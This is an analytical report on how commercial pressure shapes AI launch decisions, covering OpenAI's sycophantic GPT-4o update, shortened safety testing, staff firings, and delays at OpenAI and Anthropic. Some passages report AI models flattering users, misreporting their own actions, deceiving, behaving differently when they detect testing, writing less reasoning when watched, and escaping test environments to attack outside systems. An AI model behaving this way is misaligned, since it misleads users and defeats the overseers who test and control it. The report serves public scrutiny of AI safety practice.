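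Engadget reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases for now. With an earlier feature, Instant Checkout, merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed sale. OpenAI said that the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each had Instant Checkout enabled, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI's reason was convenience for the user, but the merchants who benefited were also the ones paying OpenAI.

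OpenAI has not ruled out advertising in Dots, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*. The company told Digiday it does not use information from a user's Dot to target advertisements. It also said a Dot might consider price, availability and reviews when shopping, but did not say how much weight each one gets.

### What outsiders cannot observe

De Freitas and colleagues could see what companion apps said but not their system prompts, or whether any company had A/B tested its farewells. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company designed a tactic deliberately or noticed that an accidental behavior worked and kept it. The OpenAI and MIT researchers published the instructions for their classifiers, so others can reuse the method, but only OpenAI can apply it to ChatGPT's conversations at scale. Outsiders also cannot link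 a person's use of ChatGPT over several years to changes in their health.

Researchers could check some of OpenAI's promises about advertising by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements. Differences between the models on free and paid accounts would complicate the comparison, and small biases would take many trials to detect.

Agents will be harder to audit in this way. De Freitas and colleagues started each conversation from scratch so that earlier chats couldn't affect the result. A Dot bases its suggestions on what it has learned about its user, so a new test account would miss much of what a long-time customer sees. The customer can't supply the missing evidence either, because the approval screen shows the item the agent picked and its price, but not the alternatives it didn't choose.

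## How user metrics chose a flattering version of ChatGPT

Outsiders can rarely see why a company picked one version of a chatbot over another. An exception is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. A later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

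### The choice of HH

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

Engineers built many versions of the April update, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH clearly won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

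Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. The team had spent years making ChatGPT friendlier, but it thought HH pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal review. The staff who objected and the company also have opposite incentives when recalling how clear the warning was. Either way, OpenAI knew that its specialists had doubts. It says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it went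 ahead because the users who had tried the update liked it. Neither account names the person who decided.

The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. Sam Altman announced that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI later said that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. The full reversal began on Monday and took about a day.

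Users liked HH in the trial but mocked it a few days later, perhaps partly because the loudest critics were not typical users. People in a trial also see only their own conversations, where praise can seem deserved. Once everyone had HH, they could compare answers and see that it praised almost anything.

### Why the tests favoured flattery

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together caused the flattery by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published while it was still investigating, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Staff who examined the training similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had given too much weight to conversations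 that users liked.

The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it from the update and found an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Such claims are hard to check because a model can invent a system prompt when asked for one.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that OpenAI relied on user feedback before April. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked a user to pick the better of two answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Schechner and colleagues found that early versions of GPT-4o that had a lot of this training barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using the method in later updates,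 despite warnings from some staff that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

This history helps explain why the A/B test was a poor safeguard. It scored the candidate models partly on the same kinds of feedback that OpenAI had used to train them. A model that had learned to win approval would do well whether or not its answers were better.

Daily return is a more independent measure, but it doesn't show why users come back. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 users return each day to the old version and 520 to the new one. The extra 20 may have found the new version more useful, or they may have started to depend on it for praise. The company sees a 4% improvement in both cases. It also counts a user who is losing touch with reality as a success if that user returns every day.

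A test for sycophancy could have exposed the problem. A researcher had described the danger in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and the company was researching related problems but had not made that work part of its release process. Neither account explains why. One plausible reason is that the tests that could block a launch were aimed mostly at malicious users, so flattery looked like a question of style. Commercial pressure may also have kept the work a low priority, but there is no direct evidence of that. Anthropic's test doesn't prove that Anthropic would have stopped a similar update, because a company can still launch a model after a bad result.

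### What one case can establish

Of the four ways oversight can weaken, the main one in the release of HH was that OpenAI overruled a warning. The warning was easy to overrule because OpenAI also tested for too few risks. If a test had given HH a bad score for sycophancy, the Model Behavior team could have cited it against the A/B test. Nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI cut the time for testing. OpenAI later made its launch rule stricter, promising to let problems of behaviour and personality block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and an A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let some users volunteer to try updates early.

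The sequence of events is well supported because OpenAI and its anonymous employees, who had different interests in telling the story, agree that favourable user data outweighed specialists' doubts. Neither account describes anyone arguing that HH would earn more money. That argument was unnecessary because OpenAI already treated users coming back each day as a sign of a good update. The case therefore shows how commercial pressure can influence a release decision through an ordinary usage metric.

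We can't tell from this case how often user metrics lead a company to choose a flattering model. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, and outsiders know in this much detail how it decided on only one of them. They know about that one because its flattery was absurd enough to become a joke. A slightly less flattering update might have gone unnoticed, and the version OpenAI restored suggests that one already had.

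That version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI said it had "more balanced responses", but Altman said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. After public complaints, OpenAI removed the most obvious flattery within days but left a milder form in place.

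Earlier signs of trouble had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, have sued OpenAI. HH was available for only a few days, so versions that stayed in use longer matter more to these cases. The cases don't establish how these people would have fared with a less flattering model, and some of them may already have been unwell.

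### A safer model that people found cold

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems and giving specific advice, but it still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

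Platformer reported that OpenAI set off a backlash among users by cutting off access to GPT-4o immediately. Some said that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model in February. By then, 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of "hundreds of millions" of daily users, so the true number may have been several times higher.

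In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", an internal alert one step below the highest. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the message. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

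The message shows that managers saw the safer model's lack of appeal as a business problem, but not that they planned to make the model less safe. There are many ways to attract 5% more users, and Jacobs noted in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* that people had also complained about GPT-5's mistakes in simple mathematics and geography.

One response was to let people choose ChatGPT's personality, with options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". OpenAI had promised this in April as a remedy for sycophancy, saying that no single personality could suit 500 million weekly users. By October it was also a way to win back people who missed GPT-4o. The two aims are compatible if "friendly" changes only the tone. In the experiments on flattery, a warm tone alone did not change how much the chatbot swayed people's judgement. A friendly personality that also agrees with whatever the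 user says is a risk, because the people most drawn to it may be those it harms most.

### The plan for erotic conversations

Altman announced a bolder change that month. OpenAI would allow erotic conversations for adults because, he said, it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

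The plan would have ended a ban on adult content that dated from 2021. At the time, OpenAI supplied the model behind Replika, and some of the app's users became distressed when the app began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got detailed, disturbing guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to use the technology as they wished. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and OpenAI prohibited adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

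In January 2026 OpenAI told its council of outside experts on well-being that it would go ahead with allowing X-rated conversations. The members unanimously objected, according to *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get access. OpenAI's age-estimation software had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million could have passed as adults. OpenAI said its software performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be completely reliable.

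One argument for the change was unrelated to growth. Some staff worried that the reasoning behind the ban resembled older arguments for suppressing LGBT material. But Altman had suggested that erotica would probably increase growth and revenue.

After two delays, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026, saying it first wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes other obstacles. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI was also dropping other consumer projects to concentrate on business customers. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported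 that the feature still had no launch date in September 2026.

The reversal shows that OpenAI can abandon a popular idea, but it is weak evidence that safety objections alone can stop a product. The company continued with the plan after its advisers objected, and gave up only once the feature also looked technically difficult and commercially unattractive. Meanwhile, it had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed the plan. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that OpenAI says the firing was over a sex discrimination case, an allegation Beiermeister denies.

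### Code red and the return to user signals

On 1 December 2025 Altman raised the alert for ChatGPT from orange to red. Google had just released a strong new model, Gemini 3, and its chatbot had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. OpenAI was making a loss and had committed more than $1 trillion to its suppliers of computing power, according to Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT*. Altman told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. OpenAI also delayed work on advertising, putting popularity ahead of a new source of income.

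Altman's memo asked for "better use of user signals", which include the one-click feedback behind the April failure. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that the memo also said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. Schechner and colleagues write that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from the large increase in daily use it produced.

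That belief may have been reasonable. OpenAI now had tests for sycophancy, and user feedback is often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a model can learn to please people in ways the new tests don't cover. When researchers filtered a booking chatbot's training data, for example, it learned a subtler way to mislead. Outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gave to user feedback after the memo. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, defended the code red as "a way of forcing company focus".

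According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*, Altman told staff that by February 2026 ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) noted that it had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI had changed too many things at once for anyone to attribute the growth to user feedback.

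### Whether return visits show usefulness

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is a fair argument for much of what people do with ChatGPT. Someone who gets bad help with a spreadsheet will probably try another tool, and a company that ignored return visits could miss serious faults.

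HH is the clearest counterexample, because more people returned to it daily and OpenAI concluded that releasing it was wrong. Return visits are most informative where users can judge the answer, as when code runs or fails. They are much less informative about personal advice, because a user may not learn for months, if ever, that the advice was bad. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would be a better measure, but it takes longer to measure than an A/B test of a few days or weeks allows, and someone who enjoys being flattered may stay satisfied for a long time.

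In December 2026 OpenAI changed its main target from weekly users to "time-discounted revenue", which counts future income at less than its face value. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff about the change and asked them to resist commercial pressures that "get in the way of the mission". The new target gives more weight to a business that pays for correct work and less to a free user who chats for hours, unless that user sees advertisements or subscribes. OpenAI plans to push both advertising and subscriptions, so it will still gain when people keep coming back.

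## What testimony and leaked records show about launch decisions

OpenAI's choice of HH left a fuller record than nearly all other launch decisions. For most others, outsiders depend on sworn testimony, leaked internal messages and interviews with anonymous employees.

A witness under oath risks prosecution for lying, and the other side's lawyers can challenge the account. But the lawyers choose the questions, so a trial about a company's charter may barely touch on its launches. Leaked internal messages are useful because they were written before anyone knew how a decision would turn out, but the leaker chooses which ones a reporter sees, and the message that explains the decision may not be among them. People who could lose their jobs for speaking openly can give anonymous interviews, but readers can't tell whether a source ran the tests or only heard about them, so they have to trust that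 the reporter checked.

Most of these sources also have a motive for what they say. Former employees may want to justify leaving, companies want to reassure customers and investors, and some critics own competing businesses. The most useful statements are often those that go against the speaker's interest, such as a company conceding that its testing was rushed.

### Launches that went ahead

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India shows why a company's denial can't settle a dispute. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. After the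 article appeared, the company confirmed that it had used an early version of the model and that the board had approved the test only afterwards. The test began before the review took place, so nobody shortened or overruled the review. The public record doesn't show whether Microsoft ignored the rule or misunderstood it.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is easier to judge because critics and defenders agree on most of the facts. In a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people said that safety staff had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

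A member of the team responsible for the tests, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to finish them, though he admitted the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed in advance and arranged for evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

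The fallback plan would have let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed, but it could help only with dangers that testers could find within a week. None of the sources claimed that OpenAI ignored a danger found in the tests, so the case is good evidence that testers had less time but poor evidence that the release was unsafe. The team member recalled concluding, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI denied cutting corners but promised to allow more time in future.

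Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened testing further. Its staff and outside groups had "just days" to test its latest models, compared with up to six months for GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A person familiar with the testing of o3, which OpenAI was about to launch, called the haste "reckless" and blamed demand for the technology.

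OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and therefore needed less time. Automation may explain part of the change, but it saves less time when people have to think of new things to try. Another of the newspaper's sources said that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. The public evidence doesn't show whether anyone missed a danger in o3 for lack of time.

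A review can also fail without time pressure. In August 2025 Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of leaked rules for Meta's chatbots, which allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

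Meta accepted the document as real, so there is little doubt about what the rules permitted. The document doesn't show how often chatbots behaved this way, or why the reviewers approved the rules. Reuters also reported, citing two people, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. This suggests a commercial motive, but there is no public evidence that the complaint influenced the reviewers. A release gate wouldn't have helped here, because the people who might have refused had already approved the rules.

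### The emails about test monitoring

The New York Times investigation *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed OpenAI executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations.

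The reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that OpenAI added no further protection afterwards depends on the employees' word. It is also uncertain whether the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the breach. People remember warnings that preceded an accident and forget the rest, which can make the decision to continue look more careless than it did at the time. Even so, the executives' reply is direct evidence, which the HH case lacked, that a launch date influenced how they treated a safety concern.

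OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. Outside researchers described a similar reluctance to listen. The security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone so far to prove the point, then later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Hacktron benefits from publicity for its discoveries, but Frenkel and colleagues saw copies of the messages.

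Launch pressure at OpenAI can't fully explain the escapes. As Frenkel and colleagues note, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked outside systems. The same pressure may have affected all of these companies, since they compete on speed, or the models may have become harder to contain than anyone expected.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and left after more than three years, criticises the company's general approach more than any single decision. In an essay for The Atlantic, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson argued that iterative deployment is bound to lead to failures because the company waits for problems to appear before fixing them. Robinson cited the Hugging Face breach and a later case in which a "kill switch"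 didn't stop an agent. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in backups so that one fault or human error doesn't cause a disaster.

A defender of iterative deployment could answer that those industries also learned much from accidents. Robinson argues that AI developers may not be able to learn this way, because a permanent loss of control over an AI system would do far more harm than a single nuclear meltdown. The disagreement is partly about whether the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from. Robinson writes from inside knowledge and under his own name, but his essay is a judgement of OpenAI's culture, so it can't show how the company made a particular launch decision.

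### Former insiders under oath

Several former OpenAI insiders testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing AI company, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich themselves.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, said the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. She left because she saw no other role there in which she could do the work she wanted.

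In cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI required huge amounts of computing power, which OpenAI obtained through deals such as the one with Microsoft. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed that much computing power but said that the mission didn't necessarily. Altman took the opposite view. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported his testimony that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful. If Altman is right, doing safety research on the most capable models requires accepting some commercial pressure. Campbell's testimony is reliable about what happened to her team, but the loss of a team that studied long-term risks doesn't show that OpenAI tested its next product less carefully.

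Tasha McCauley, a former board member, said in a recorded deposition that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it, and she described resistance to oversight. Helen Toner, another former director, testified about the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. Both lost their seats when he returned, so they had reason to defend their decision, but they were among the few who knew what the board had been told. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and two former OpenAI executives to attack Altman's honesty. Altman answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

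One of the most specific allegations about a launch came in a hypothetical question that Musk's lawyer put to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations. The lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but the greater limitation is that he had no knowledge of the launch, so his answer about what a good board should do doesn't show whether Altman did any of this.

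The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had put profit ahead of its mission, because the judge dismissed the case after an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury took two hours to reach that finding, which the judge accepted, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### The dismissal of three safety employees

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

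All three say the company's reasons were pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though never in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The three warned in a joint letter that the firings were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

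OpenAI said that the three employees it had fired had repeatedly broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also circulated a memo in which a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The company did not disclose exactly what each person had done (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

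Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may break a rule that the company usually enforces only against people it finds inconvenient. The best check would be to compare these cases with similar violations by staff who hadn't worked with outside investigators. Only OpenAI has those records, and it may have legitimate reasons for keeping details of a personnel dispute private.

The firings may affect how much evidence about future launches reaches the public, though they are not evidence about a particular launch. Employees can decide that talking to an evaluator is risky without knowing whether the three were treated unfairly. If fewer people speak as a result, a company could appear to have overruled fewer warnings without having changed how it makes decisions.

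### Launches and training that companies held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and reporting its work accurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model misreported its own actions in some tests and was more deceptive overall than its predecessor.

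Jain also described a trade-off with what the company calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Customers who want an agent to finish long tasks would pay for that persistence, but a persistent model may also keep going when it reaches a limit on its authority. The fault that stopped the model's release was therefore closely related to the quality that made it useful, and OpenAI chose to give up some usefulness.

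The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been good publicity. But other circumstances made the decision easier. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and had said that others would follow soon. OpenAI also expected to train later models from the same base, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), so it didn't have to write off most of what it had spent. After the Hugging Face breach, another accident would also have been unusually damaging to its reputation.

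The decision may still have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model it had no substitute for. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with faulty brakes.

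GPT-6 Astra is a mixed case. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that the model was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not continue in real use. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. The testers' report was not a finding that the model was dangerous, but a company that stops a launch only when it has evidence of danger will release more models than one that requires evidence of safety.

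Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also delayed the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after safety staff warned him in February 2025 that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release new models, and he was completing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Further tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. This is the clearest example of a leader accepting a commercial disadvantage because of a specific warning, although the delay was short.

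### What a six-week delay is worth

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a longer delay. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted time to improve security and the model's alignment with human intentions, and said no particular incident had led to the decision. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

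The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, reached a very different estimate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that its model suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks, although he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues, so the run can use what researchers learn in the meantime.

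Amodei and Lifland are partly measuring different things. If Anthropic leads its closest competitor by three months and launches its next model six weeks late, it would lose half of that lead, which is a real commercial sacrifice. The delay could still have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, because that depends on research across many models.

Lifland's estimate for another of Anthropic's commitments supports this explanation. The company said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If it did this throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. The wait is shorter than six weeks, but it applies to every new model and so slows how quickly each one can help build the next. All these figures depend on a forecasting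 model with wide uncertainty. Lifland favours pausing AI research altogether, so he has no reason to flatter Anthropic.

### Whether safety warnings serve the companies that give them

Critics also argue that announcements warning of dangerous AI benefit the leading companies by making their products seem powerful, or by encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quoted the accusation but concluded from years of covering companies that Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

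A company's leader can be sincerely worried about AI and still have a conflict of interest. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei is worried but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf argues that the company's proposals all favour Anthropic, and that only regulation backed by serious penalties can restrain the industry. Amodei himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can make the risks of AI worse.

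Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case that the timing is suspicious. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic released a new model ten days later. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and it announced the training delay eleven days later. But Anthropic had a launch or a major financing event on 22 September, 26 October, 9 November and 19 November. About four-fifths of the days from 12 September to 30 November fell within ten days of at least one of these events, so a warning published on a random day would probably have looked well timed too. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned the dates.

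Its stronger point is that outsiders can't check the delay. Only Anthropic knows when it had planned to begin training, and it alone will decide when its safety work is good enough for training to start. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's October share prospectus, in which the company told investors that it had put off training a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties. The company also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue, which it would be unlikely to say about a marketing device.

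The share price is less informative. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. But a major stock index also added the company that day, and funds that track the index had to buy its shares.

A leaked draft bill is better evidence that Anthropic's public and private positions can differ. In October 2026, Politico reported on the draft, which the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Tech Trenches, it would have overridden some state rules on AI safety and let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, in cases of imminent and very serious harm. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the part about state law. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The draft suggests that a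 company can want regulation and still try to limit its reach.

The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang, who called them "doomsday narratives", runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips to AI companies in a slowdown. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Some researchers with no AI product to sell give warnings at least as severe as Amodei's, though Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that they belong to a small, closely connected group. A company's commercial motive is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company, but it doesn't show that a warning is false. In the race models, a company that truly feared disaster would also want rules that slowed its rivals.

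Neither pure cynicism nor pure idealism explains Anthropic's record. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

### Why the cases can't be turned into a rate

The table puts the main cases together. In the first five, oversight weakened, and in the last three, a company held back.

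| Case | Pressure | Who objected | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Not known | A former OpenAI researcher, publicly in 2024 | Microsoft | Test began before the safety board's review |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Launch date in May | Safety staff | OpenAI's leaders | One week of testing, then launch |
| OpenAI's models, early 2025 | Competition and demand | Anonymous people familiar with testing | Not named | Testing cut to days |
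| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Possibly a wish for livelier chatbots | Nobody publicly known | Legal, policy and engineering staff, and chief ethicist | Approved, then changed after Reuters asked |
| OpenAI's test monitoring, 2026 | Releasing models on time | Two employees | Unnamed executives | Testing continued, reportedly with no added protection |
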